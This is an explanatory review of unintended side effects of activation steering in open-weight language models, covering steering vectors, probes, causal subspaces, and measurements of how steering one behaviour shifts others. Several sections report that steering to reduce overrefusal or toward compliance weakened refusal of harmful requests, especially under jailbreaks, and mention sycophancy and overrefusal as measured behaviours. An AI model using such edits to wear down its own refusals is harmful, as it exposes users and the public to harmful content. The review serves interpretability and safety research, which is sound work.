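# Unintended side effects of activation steering and how identifying causal subspaces reduces them

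## What steering and activation patching do, and what counts as a side effect

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. To get shorter answers, for example, a researcher finds a pattern in the activations that accompanies short answers and adds more of it as the model writes. Activation patching also edits activations, but its purpose is to find out which ones matter for the output. It does this by copying some of them from one run into another. Steering takes little compute and its strength is adjustable, but it rarely changes only the intended behaviour.

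Steering for one trait can weaken another. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to be concise. A second model compared each reply with one written without a style instruction, and the concise replies seemed more expert in only 28% of comparisons. To restore expertise, the researchers kept the concise prompt and added a vector for "expert" to the activations. The expert win rate rose to 66%, but the concise win rate fell from 81% to 37%, so the steered replies now seemed less concise overall than those written without a style instruction.

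Steering toward brevity also has side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Google's Gemma-3-4B toward minimal answers. Between the lowest and highest strengths they tested, the model's score for giving examples fell by 0.92 and its score for initiative fell by 0.90, both on scales from 1 to 4.

Editing activations requires access to the model's internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models with up to about 70 billion parameters.

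### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the standard design for such models, assigns each token a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama 2 7B, used in several experiments below, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

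Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the layers as successive additions to a running total. Each layer has an attention block, which gathers information from the current and earlier token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes the result at a single position. Both add their output to the vector that is already there:

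x_mid = x_old + attention output

x_new = x_mid + feed-forward output

This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token. The stream accumulates, so a vector added at layer 16 becomes part of the input to every later layer, and it also reaches later token positions through attention. The edit therefore feeds into computations that the researcher may never have examined.

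Most steering work assumes that an attribute corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of an activation's coordinates. Editing a single coordinate seldom isolates an attribute because, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, single neurons respond to several kinds of feature. How far an activation extends along a direction (its dot product with a vector of length one in that direction) indicates how strongly the attribute is present. In a clear example, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, plotted the activations of LLaMA-2-13B and 70B on simple statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", and the true statements separated from the false ones along the two directions of greatest variation.

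The directions for different attributes need not be orthogonal. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along one also adds 3 units along the other. Only an experiment can show whether those 3 units change what the model writes.

### Three ways to edit an activation

The commonest edit is addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the attribute. Ong and colleagues also multiply the steering term by a constant for each layer, to make strengths comparable between layers, and apply the edit at every token of the prompt and the reply. The edit adds the same vector regardless of h, so an activation that already shows the attribute strongly is pushed as far as one that shows it weakly.

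Projection removal deletes instead of adding:

h' = (I − BBᵀ)h

The columns of B are orthonormal directions, meaning each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. All the combinations of these columns form a subspace. The product BBᵀh is the projection of h onto that subspace, which is the part of h that lies inside it, and the formula subtracts this part. With a single direction b, the edit reduces to h − (b·h)b. The edit has no strength to tune, but it also deletes anything else the model stores along the same directions, and it cannot give the attribute a new value.

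An interchange intervention does give it a new value, by borrowing one from another input:

h' = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The researcher runs the model on a source input and stores the activation h_source, then runs it on a base input up to the same layer, where the activation is h_base. The formula replaces the part of h_base inside the subspace spanned by P's orthonormal columns with the corresponding part of h_source, and the run continues from there. In an example from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the base input is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source input is "Tokyo is a large city". If the model answers "Asia" after the swap, the subspace encodes the continent. The researcher then makes the same swap under the prompt "People in Paris speak". If the answer is still "French", the subspace separates continent from language.

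Huang and colleagues prefer swaps because most possible edits set the model's activations to values that no input would produce. A swap takes its replacement values from a real run, although the resulting mixture of Paris and Tokyo may still be one that no input would produce.

When P spans the entire space, PPᵀ is the identity matrix and h' is h_source. This is whole-state patching, which involves no learning. Marks and Tegmark used it to find where LLaMA-2-13B represents whether a statement is true. Their base prompt ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether it was true; the source prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the model's output from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Three groups of activations had a strong effect: those over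 the city's name, those over the end of the statement and its full stop, and those over the last token, where the model had already formed its answer. These results show where to intervene, but not which of the thousands of directions at that place carry the attribute.

### Where a steering vector comes from

Researchers usually compute the steering vector v in one of two ways, both using activations on examples with and without the attribute. The first is to train a linear probe, a linear model that predicts the attribute from an activation, and use its weight vector w as v. The second is to use the difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation on examples with the attribute and μ₋ is the average on examples without it.

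The two directions can differ because training a probe finds the direction along which the two groups are easiest to tell apart, while subtracting the means finds how the average activation moves when the attribute changes. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the directions for truth and some other feature are not at right angles, and the other feature varies from statement to statement regardless of truth. This variation makes true and false statements harder to separate along the truth direction. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, compensates by tilting w away from the interfering feature, so w no longer points along truth.

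The tilt has an exact form when the two groups have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how activations scatter around their group's average. With normally distributed activations and unlimited data,

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

*WAQS* (2026) explains that the inverse covariance gives more weight to directions in which each group varies little. For example, if an attribute raises two coordinates by one unit each, the difference in means is (1, 1). If the coordinates are uncorrelated within each group and have variances of 4 and 0.25, the probe's direction is (0.25, 4). This lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, about 41 degrees from the difference in means. The second coordinate is better for detecting the attribute, but the attribute changes both equally. If Σ is the identity matrix, the two directions are the same.

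Steering vectors from different methods can also differ in length. If every example with the attribute differs from its partner without it by the same vector, the mean of the differences recovers that vector exactly. According to *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), a classifier produces a much shorter vector in roughly the right direction, so the same α has a weaker effect unless someone rescales the vector.

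One weakness of the difference in means is that it includes everything that differs between the two sets on average. Marks and Tegmark suggest that in statements about cities, truth may correlate with how closely the words are associated, since "Beijing" and "China" are associated even when no one is asserting anything. To break this correlation, they added negated statements, in which it is reversed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can separate the sets better because its training uses every example, not only the two averages. But a probe detects correlation, so the model may not use the probe's direction when it writes, even if that direction separates the sets well.

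### What counts as a side effect

The target attribute is the property or behaviour that the researcher set out to change. A side effect is any change the edit causes in something else, compared with the same model on the same prompts without the edit. It can be an improvement or a deterioration. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that some weak edits improved scores nobody had targeted, and these improvements count as side effects because they show that the edit affected more than its target.

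*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measures side effects by building an edit that turns one concept into another, then applying it to questions about a third concept that the model normally answers correctly. On Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's own method made 21% of those answers wrong.

The term "side effect" covers quite different problems. One is a loss of fluency or general ability. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be "educational" cut its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what it would score by guessing among the four options. Automatic checks can miss this kind of damage. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a model steered hard toward obeying a rule about verb tense gave a reply that passed the tense check but drifted into phrases like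 "you have long since stopped" and never answered the question.

Other side effects change a related behaviour but leave the text fluent. One example is the trade-off between concise and expert answers. Ong and colleagues also found that steering Gemma-3-4B to use analogies made its answers simpler for novices, by 0.89 points.

Steering can also change behaviours with no apparent connection to the target. In the same model, steering toward hardening software against attack raised initiative by 0.92 points, and steering toward explaining policies clearly lowered the punchiness of advertising copy by 0.89. A shared factor, such as longer answers, may explain some of these odd pairings. Such changes are the hardest to anticipate, and some affect safety. Ong and colleagues cite several studies in which steering toward a harmless style or toward benign compliance made a model less likely to refuse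 harmful requests.

Some changes outside the target are desirable, so an edit can spread too little as well as too much. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, the model should also place Paris in Asia, because it would contradict itself if it still answered "Europe". *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument for methods that rewrite a fact stored in a model, and reports that prominent methods often failed to update related facts in its tests.

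Benchmarks do not always allow for this. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues compute an isolation score by editing the feature for one attribute, asking the model about the others, and counting how often its old answers survive. They note that a city's country entails its continent, yet if an edit moves Paris to Japan and the model then places it in Asia, the score falls. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that uses part of the same data, also treats country, continent and language as separate variables. This choice is defensible in the RAVEL experiments, which test whether a model stores the attributes separately, because a pair that cannot be separated is informative about how the model organises its knowledge. But as a measure of unwanted change, the score is too harsh wherever one attribute determines another.

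A workable rule is that a change doesn't count as a side effect if the target's new value makes the other attribute's old value impossible. A place in Japan cannot be in Europe, so a change of continent is not a side effect. Its population could still speak French, so a switch to Japanese is a side effect, even if many users would welcome it. Behaviours are harder to classify than facts. Giving fewer examples may be part of giving a minimal answer, while losing initiative looks more like a side effect, though reasonable people could disagree.

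Apart from such consequences, the central question is which part of an activation a researcher can change so that only the target attribute changes. In the interchange formula, this means choosing P. A P that spans the whole space carries over everything the activation holds about Tokyo, and an empty P carries over nothing. Between those extremes, Huang and colleagues found that larger subspaces generally changed the target attribute more often but also changed other attributes more often. Researchers look for a causal subspace, a set of directions through which interventions show the attribute to affect the output. A probe's weights or a difference in means is a one-dimensional guess at such a subspace, based only on activations, before anyone has tested what happens when they change.

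## How side effects are measured and how common they are

Researchers find side effects only by measuring behaviours other than the one they are steering. If they steer a model toward brevity and score only brevity and fluency, they will not notice if it stops volunteering advice. The number of side effects they find therefore depends on which other behaviours they measure, which prompts they use and how they score the answers.

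### Steering and scoring 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues measured side effects systematically by steering models toward each behaviour on a fixed list and scoring all the others. In their cross-effect matrix, each row is a steered behaviour, each column is a scored behaviour, and each entry shows how much steering the first changed the second.

The list has 67 behaviours from seven areas: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. The models were Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the researchers took these steps:

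1. They computed a steering vector for each behaviour as a difference in means, using about 50 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair expressed the behaviour and the other suppressed it.
2. They checked that each vector changed its own behaviour in the intended direction. On each Gemma model 52 vectors passed, and on Qwen 47 did. The behaviours whose vectors failed stayed in the study as possible side effects.
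3. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text stayed coherent. They then chose five evenly spaced strengths in that range.
4. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times. The prompts came from six sets, including ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), coding problems and borderline-harmful questions, because a behaviour can only change where it has an occasion to appear.
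5. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
6. For each prompt and each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, and recorded its slope.

This took about 128,000 answers per model. The matrix entry for steered behaviour i and scored behaviour j is the average slope over the 96 prompts, M_ij. To express it in points on the judge's scale, the researchers multiplied it by w_i, the width of the range of strengths for behaviour i:

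Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

For example, if the score for giving examples rises steadily from 2.0 at strength −2 to 2.4 at strength 2, the slope is 0.1, the width is 4 and Δ is 0.4. Δ is the difference between steering strongly away from a behaviour and steering strongly toward it, so the change from the unsteered model is about half as large.

Some slopes will differ from zero by chance. The researchers tested each average slope against its variation between prompts:

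t_ij = M_ij / (s_ij / √96)

where s_ij is the standard deviation of the 96 slopes. Each Gemma model has 52 × 66 = 3,432 pairs to test, so the usual 5% threshold would produce about 170 false positives even if steering had no side effects at all. They therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold until only about 5% of the pairs that pass should be false positives.

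### How common and how large the side effects were

Between a third and a half of the pairs passed:

| Model | Pairs tested | Significant pairs | Side effects per steered behaviour | Median size (points) | Share above half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3,432 | 1,124 (33%) | 22 | 0.20 | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3,432 | 1,676 (49%) | 32 | 0.25 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,102 | 1,562 (50%) | 33 | 0.25 | 22% |

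The number of side effects varied widely between steered behaviours. On Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9. The largest side effect on that model came from steering toward explaining policies clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

Most of the side effects were small. Each steered behaviour had one or two side effects larger than half a point on Gemma-3-4B and about seven on each of the other models. The experiment could miss changes smaller than about 0.1 points, so a larger one would probably find more significant pairs. The 33–50% figure is best read as the share of pairs with a detectable change, which is much larger than the share with a change users would notice.

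Many of the side effects are also versions of the same change, in which a vector makes the model either more elaborate or more terse. This pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. When initiative rises, examples and step-by-step teaching also increase, while punchiness and minimal answers decline.

Longer answers have more room for examples, but length accounts for at most 19% of the variance. When Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that length predicted, the leading pattern still explained 71–76% of the remaining variance. Overlap between the judge's scoring instructions is not the main explanation either, because the leading pattern explained only 9–10% of the variance in scores of unsteered text.

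For roughly half of the significant pairs, most of the effect lay outside the pattern, and at least 80% kept their sign after the researchers subtracted it. Steering therefore has one broad side effect, changing how much the model elaborates, and many narrower ones.

### How far to trust the judge and the controls

All these numbers depend on a language model's scores. The results are repeatable. When the researchers rebuilt each matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86. A second judge, Qwen-3.6-27B, re-scored some of the answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's, though two language models can make the same mistakes.

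The comparison with human ratings is less reassuring. One researcher rated 20 answers for each of 15 prominent behaviours by correcting ratings drafted by a language model, without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours reached the researchers' pass mark of 0.70: harmful-intent detection, empathy, simplicity for novices and use of analogies. Initiative and giving examples, which appear in most of the largest side effects, fell short. The evidence that steering changes many scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that each score measures the behaviour it is named after.

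A large enough push in any direction can change what a model writes, so studies of side effects also need a control. Researchers compare the steering vector with random vectors. In Ong and colleagues' control, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, compared with a median side effect of 0.20 to 0.25. However, the control covered just six entries of the matrix and used one random seed.

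Random directions are also an easy control to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including those that most affect the output. Beating this control shows that the choice of direction matters, but a vector for an unrelated behaviour might have had the same side effects. The shared elaboration pattern suggests this is often so, which makes vectors for other behaviours a more demanding control.

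### Why a model can pass the usual checks and still fail

Even a long list of behaviours can miss a side effect if the prompts are too easy. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity, the extent to which steering changes only its target, into three parts:

- **General specificity:** the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, such as answering exam questions.
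- **Control specificity:** the model keeps a closely related behaviour that should not change.
- **Robust specificity:** the model still keeps that related behaviour when the inputs are unusual or adversarial.

One of the two tasks was to reduce overrefusal, where a model rejects harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour to preserve was refusing harmful requests. The robustness test used 2,500 prompts, made by putting each of 25 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) in front of each of 100 harmful requests.

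The study tested five steering methods on four instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The percentages are from before and after steering with a difference-in-means vector. A separate model for detecting harmful content provided the safety scores.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Answers harmless requests that look harmful | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
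|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 55 → 48 | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 7B | 62 → 59 | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3B | 49 → 50 | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2B | 29 → 29 | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

None of the changes in MMLU accuracy were statistically significant. Safety fell by at most 8 points on plain harmful requests, but by 15 to 28 points with a jailbreak. Nearly all the other combinations of method and model also lost safety under jailbreaks. Adding refusals of harmful requests to the examples that defined the vector did not prevent the loss. Partial orthogonalization, which removes some of the steering direction's overlap with the direction for genuine refusals, did not prevent it either. With this method, safety on Llama 8B fell by 3 points on plain harmful requests and 25 points with a jailbreak.

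The other task was to make models follow a supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. If the text says that Duke won the 1994 US college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won, the steered model should answer "Duke". It should still answer "Arkansas" when there is no text (control) or when the text is a distracting one about a different year's championship (robustness). On Qwen 7B, a difference-in-means vector raised the share of answers that followed the text from 55% to 80%. Accuracy without a text fell only from 42% to 40%, but accuracy with a distracting text fell from 25% to 4%.

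The gap between the two kinds of test has a plausible geometric explanation. Goyal and Daumé plotted activations along their two directions of greatest variation and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. Suppose a plain harmful request lies 5 units on the refusing side of the boundary and a jailbroken one lies 1 unit on that side. A vector that pushes both 2 units toward compliance would make the model answer the jailbroken request but still refuse the plain one, so a test on plain requests would show no harm. This explanation fits the results, but a two-dimensional plot cannot establish that it describes what happens inside the model.

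Tuning the steering strength can widen the gap between behaviour in the control test and behaviour under a jailbreak. The researchers chose the strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with plain harmful ones, which protects the behaviour in the control test but does nothing to protect it under a jailbreak. Tuning on jailbreaks as well might help, though Goyal and Daumé warn that the benefit may not extend to new attacks.

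### How steering one safety behaviour affects others

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, brought together 17 datasets to measure how safety-related behaviours affect one another. The datasets cover seven areas:

- harmful answers
- demographic bias
- hallucination
- social behaviours, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation
- reasoning
- honesty and factual accuracy
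- moral and political judgement

The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to produce more harmful answers, fewer hallucinations or less bias.

The study compared five methods. DIM removes a difference-in-means direction from the activations, and ACE does the same but then restores a fixed average value. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a difference-in-means vector computed from multiple-choice prompts. PCA and LAT add directions found by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

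Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root mean square change over all n datasets outside the target area:

entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ_d (y_d,steered − y_d)²]

Here y_d is the score on dataset d. Because the changes are squared, improvements count as much as losses, and one large change counts for more than several small ones with the same total. For example, the entanglement is 10 if four scores change by 0, 0, 0 and 20 points, but only 5 if each changes by 5 points.

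Social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. In the most affected areas, entanglement exceeded 10 points on Llama and was about 5 on the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 points throughout. Testing only on exam-style benchmarks would therefore have missed most of the side effects.

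The side effects also differed between models:

- **Harmful answers:** Making Llama answer harmful requests also severely worsened its explicit bias and its moral judgement. On Qwen the same intervention had a negligible effect on both.
- **Hallucination:** Steering models to stop contradicting a supplied text made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. On Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average.
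- **Bias:** The target scores improved by less than 20%, possibly because the models already did well. Steering against bias also changed hallucination rates on Gemma and Qwen, in ways that were hard to predict.

Siu and colleagues also divided each method's improvement in the target by its entanglement, to show how much it achieved relative to its side effects. For harmful answers, ACE did best on all three models, with ratios from 6.0 to 9.4. For hallucination, no method scored above 1.8 on any model. These results were obtained with a filter that discards any edit that changes the model's next-word predictions too much on ordinary prompts. Without the filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

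The political results need some caution because, in the main experiments, steered Llama answered two-thirds of the political questions with something other than a permitted answer. The results are therefore based on the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted answers. This allows every question to be scored, but the measured shift is often between two answers the model would not have given.

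A side effect can register as success in a single summary score. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares the effects of steering meant to reduce social bias in pretrained models and in fine-tuned models, which have had further training. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. Aggregate scores hid this difference.

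The paper suggests that fine-tuning concentrates activations along fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but most practical steering uses fine-tuned chat models, so a finding of few side effects in a pretrained model may not carry over.

### Whether the vector controls the meaning or the label

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because a higher score for the right option may have nothing to do with its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by keeping the steering vector fixed and changing how the answers were labelled.

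Each example in their main dataset, NormBank, describes a behaviour in a particular setting, and the model has to classify the behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. They computed the vectors from prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected, so a vector that steers from taboo toward expected also steers from A toward C. They then relabelled the options, for example so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. With these new labels, the vector should favour A if it controls the meaning, but still favour C if it controls the label.

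The table shows the average results for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each number is the change in the log-probability of the target option relative to the option the vector steers away from, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B, C | Change if the target is the original letter | Change if the target is the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
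| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original labels, steering multiplied the odds of the target option over the other by about 100. That result overstates how well the vectors controlled meaning, because under every relabelling they affected the choice of letter more than the choice of meaning. In the two cases where all three labels moved to different options, steering made the intended meaning slightly less likely.

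Further tests replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers, and reordered the rows. The effect weakened but still depended more on an option's place in the sequence of labels (C, Z or 3) than on its row on the page.

To find which part of the vector caused the letter effect, Gao and colleagues calculated which directions in the activations most affected the model's preference for one letter over another. The part of the vector along those directions contained 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest kept 1.0%. Removing the letter-related part did not make steering follow the meaning of the answers any better. The letter effect almost disappeared when the researchers took the vector from a point in the prompt before the answer options.

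The result does not hold for every model and dataset. In the test that also varied the symbols and row order, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter. A dataset on logical relations between sentences gave the same overall result as NormBank, again except in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where models classify actions as bad, OK or good, the vectors followed the meaning under all five relabellings. The layer may explain part of this difference, since the Social Chemistry experiment steered at middle layers and the letter effect on NormBank appeared mainly at later ones.

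Multiple-choice scores can also be a poor guide to what a model does in ordinary writing. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for Llama 2 chat models on both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The refusal vector greatly increased refusal in multiple choice but did not clearly increase it in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score but made open-ended answers more sycophantic. Only the hallucination vector had the intended effect in both. The human check was stronger here than in the cross-effect matrix. People scored 180 answers without knowing the condition, and their scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the judges' scores.

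These findings also affect how researchers count side effects, because a vector that makes a model more likely to answer C could change its score on any multiple-choice benchmark, even one for an unrelated ability, without changing its knowledge or beliefs. Several of the datasets in STEERINGSAFETY are multiple choice, and its version of CAA computes vectors from multiple-choice prompts. Repeating the tests with relabelled answers would show how many of the measured changes remain.

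### A favourable case: steering the output language

Steering can also have far fewer side effects. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) changed the language in which seven models of about 1 to 27 billion parameters answered. For each layer, he ran a principal component analysis on activations from the same sentences in two languages and chose the component that best separated the languages. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations switched the output between English and Chinese, and it also worked in experiments with Spanish.

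Random vectors of the same length had little effect. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering toward Chinese produced text in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector. Language is easier to score than initiative or empathy because counting Chinese characters doesn't require a judge.

To see whether the model could still do its job, Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 multiple-choice science questions in English and steered it toward Chinese:

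| Condition | Correct answers | Valid final answer | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 92.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt asking for Chinese | 85.5% | 99% | 70.5% |
| Moderate steering | 80.5% | 87% | 98% |
| Strong steering | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Moderate steering reduced accuracy by 11.5 points, but most of the loss came from answers in an invalid format. Of the 174 valid answers, 92.5% were correct, about the same as without steering. This comparison may slightly favor steering, because it excludes the questions that led to invalid answers, which could have been harder. Asking for Chinese in the prompt also reduced accuracy, and the difference between prompting and moderate steering was not statistically significant.

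There is less evidence on whether steering preserves meaning. Srivastav used a language model to compare steered and unsteered answers. For successful switches from Chinese to English on the same model, the answers averaged 3.22 out of 4 for preserved meaning, and 72% were judged to have kept their facts. These figures come from only 18 answers. Across the wider set of experiments, strong or badly placed steering often changed the content as well as the language.

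The usable range of layers and strengths varied greatly. On a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, 82.5% of outputs across all the layers and strengths he tried were successful and not repetitive when steering from Chinese to English, compared with only 6.6% when steering from English to Chinese. In every model and direction for which he tested all depths, sufficiently strong edits in the later layers caused repetition or other breakdowns, typically starting about three-quarters of the way through the network. A high language score can be misleading in those layers, because text that repeats one Chinese phrase is still entirely in Chinese.

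## Why a direction that a probe reads from can be a bad direction to steer along

Steering with a probe's weight vector can fail in two ways. The edit may barely change the target attribute, because the vector points mostly along directions that have no effect on the model's output. Or the edit may change other attributes along with the target, because information about those other attributes made the probe more accurate.

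*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the target, and that later layers may never use what it detects. Either problem can make the probe's direction a bad one to steer along.

### A worked example with two attributes

Suppose a model's replies have two attributes. A is +1 for a formal reply and −1 for a casual one, and B is +1 for a long reply and −1 for a short one. In the researcher's examples the attributes have a correlation of 0.6, so they match in 80% of cases. The activation has only two coordinates:

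h = (A + noise of variance 1, B + noise of variance 0.01)

The first coordinate controls formality and the second controls length. The researcher wants to change formality alone, which means moving the activation by (2, 0).

The difference in means is (2, 1.2). Its second entry isn't zero because B averages 0.6 among formal replies and −0.6 among casual ones.

Linear discriminant analysis gives the probe's direction as w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Among replies of equal formality, the first coordinate has a variance of 1. The second has a variance of 0.65, of which 0.64 (1 − 0.6²) comes from differences in length and 0.01 from noise. Dividing each entry of the difference in means by its variance gives w ∝ (2, 1.85).

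| Direction | Change in B's coordinate per unit of A's | Separation of formal and casual replies |
|---|---|---|
| Change A alone: (2, 0) | 0 | 2.00 |
| Difference in means: (2, 1.2) | 0.60 | 2.45 |
| Probe: (2, 1.85) | 0.92 | 2.49 |

Separation is the distance between the two group averages along the direction, in within-group standard deviations. The probe's direction separates the groups best, but steering along it also has the largest side effect on length. The second coordinate records length with hardly any noise, and length is a good clue to formality, so a detector should use that coordinate, but an edit shouldn't change it because that would also change the length.

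The problem would not show up in the probe's score. Changing A alone raises the score by 2 × 2 = 4. Adding 0.54 times the weight vector also raises it by 4, but moves the activation by (1.08, 1.00), which is only about halfway from casual to formal and also halfway from short to long.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls adding a probe's weight vector to an activation a type mismatch, because the vector is a rule for measuring activations and adding it treats it as a movement. The paper studies the last layer, where the model turns an activation into probabilities for the next token. There, a different edit based on the same probe can reach the same probe score while changing the rest of the output as little as possible, provided that the target concept and the rest vary independently in the output probabilities. In one test on Gemma-3-4B, the goal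 was to change verbs such as "maintain" to "maintains". Adding the probe vector also made the unrelated word "to" more likely along the way, while the alternative edit moved probability directly from one verb form to the other.

A probe's direction can also have a smaller side effect than the difference in means. Swapping the two noise levels in the example changes the within-group variances to 0.01 and 1.64 and the probe's direction to (200, 0.73). Steering along this direction moves B's coordinate by only 0.004 per unit of A's, while the difference in means still moves it by 0.6. The probe has the larger side effect only when, among replies of equal formality, the second coordinate varies less than the first. This variation includes real differences in length as well as noise, so recording length precisely doesn't guarantee that the probe has the larger side effect.

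In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin. They found the true direction for each feature by comparing an image model's activations for the same image with and without it. In every convolutional layer of the network they examined most closely, a linear classifier separated images with the feature from images without it better than the difference in means did, but the difference in means was closer to the true direction.

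Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, reached a similar result with another image model. They wanted the model to classify birds without relying on whether the background was land or water. A difference in means worked better for this than the probes they tried. They computed it from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so the type of bird could not affect the difference.

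In language models, the direction a probe learns and the difference in means are sometimes almost identical. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two on a Llama and a Qwen model, using a logistic-regression probe. For compassion, their average cosine similarity was 0.99 on Llama and 0.98 on Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama but only 0.80 on Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. The choice of method therefore seems to matter most when the attribute is hard to detect.

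### Why unregularised probes favour directions the model doesn't use

A probe can also read from a direction that has almost no effect on anything. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains how this happens for probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth.

Ordinary least squares, the unregularised method, chooses the weights that minimise the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The calculation is simplest along the activations' principal components, which are perpendicular directions whose coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Because they are uncorrelated, each weight can be found separately. For one component, let z_j be example j's coordinate and f_j its target value, both measured from their averages. The weight w minimises

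Σ_j (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σ_j z_j² + λ) = Σ_j z_j f_j. Dividing by the number of examples n then gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate. With no penalty, λ is zero and the weight is cov / variance.

Now take a component that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample its covariance won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Dividing by the variance σ_v² gives a typical least-squares weight of

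σ_f / (σ_v √n)

The less the component varies, the larger this weight becomes. The penalty prevents this because the divisor can no longer fall below λ/n.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One component, which affects the output, has a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 0.8 with the target. Another component has no effect on the output. Its standard deviation is 0.001, and by chance its covariance with the target is 0.000011.

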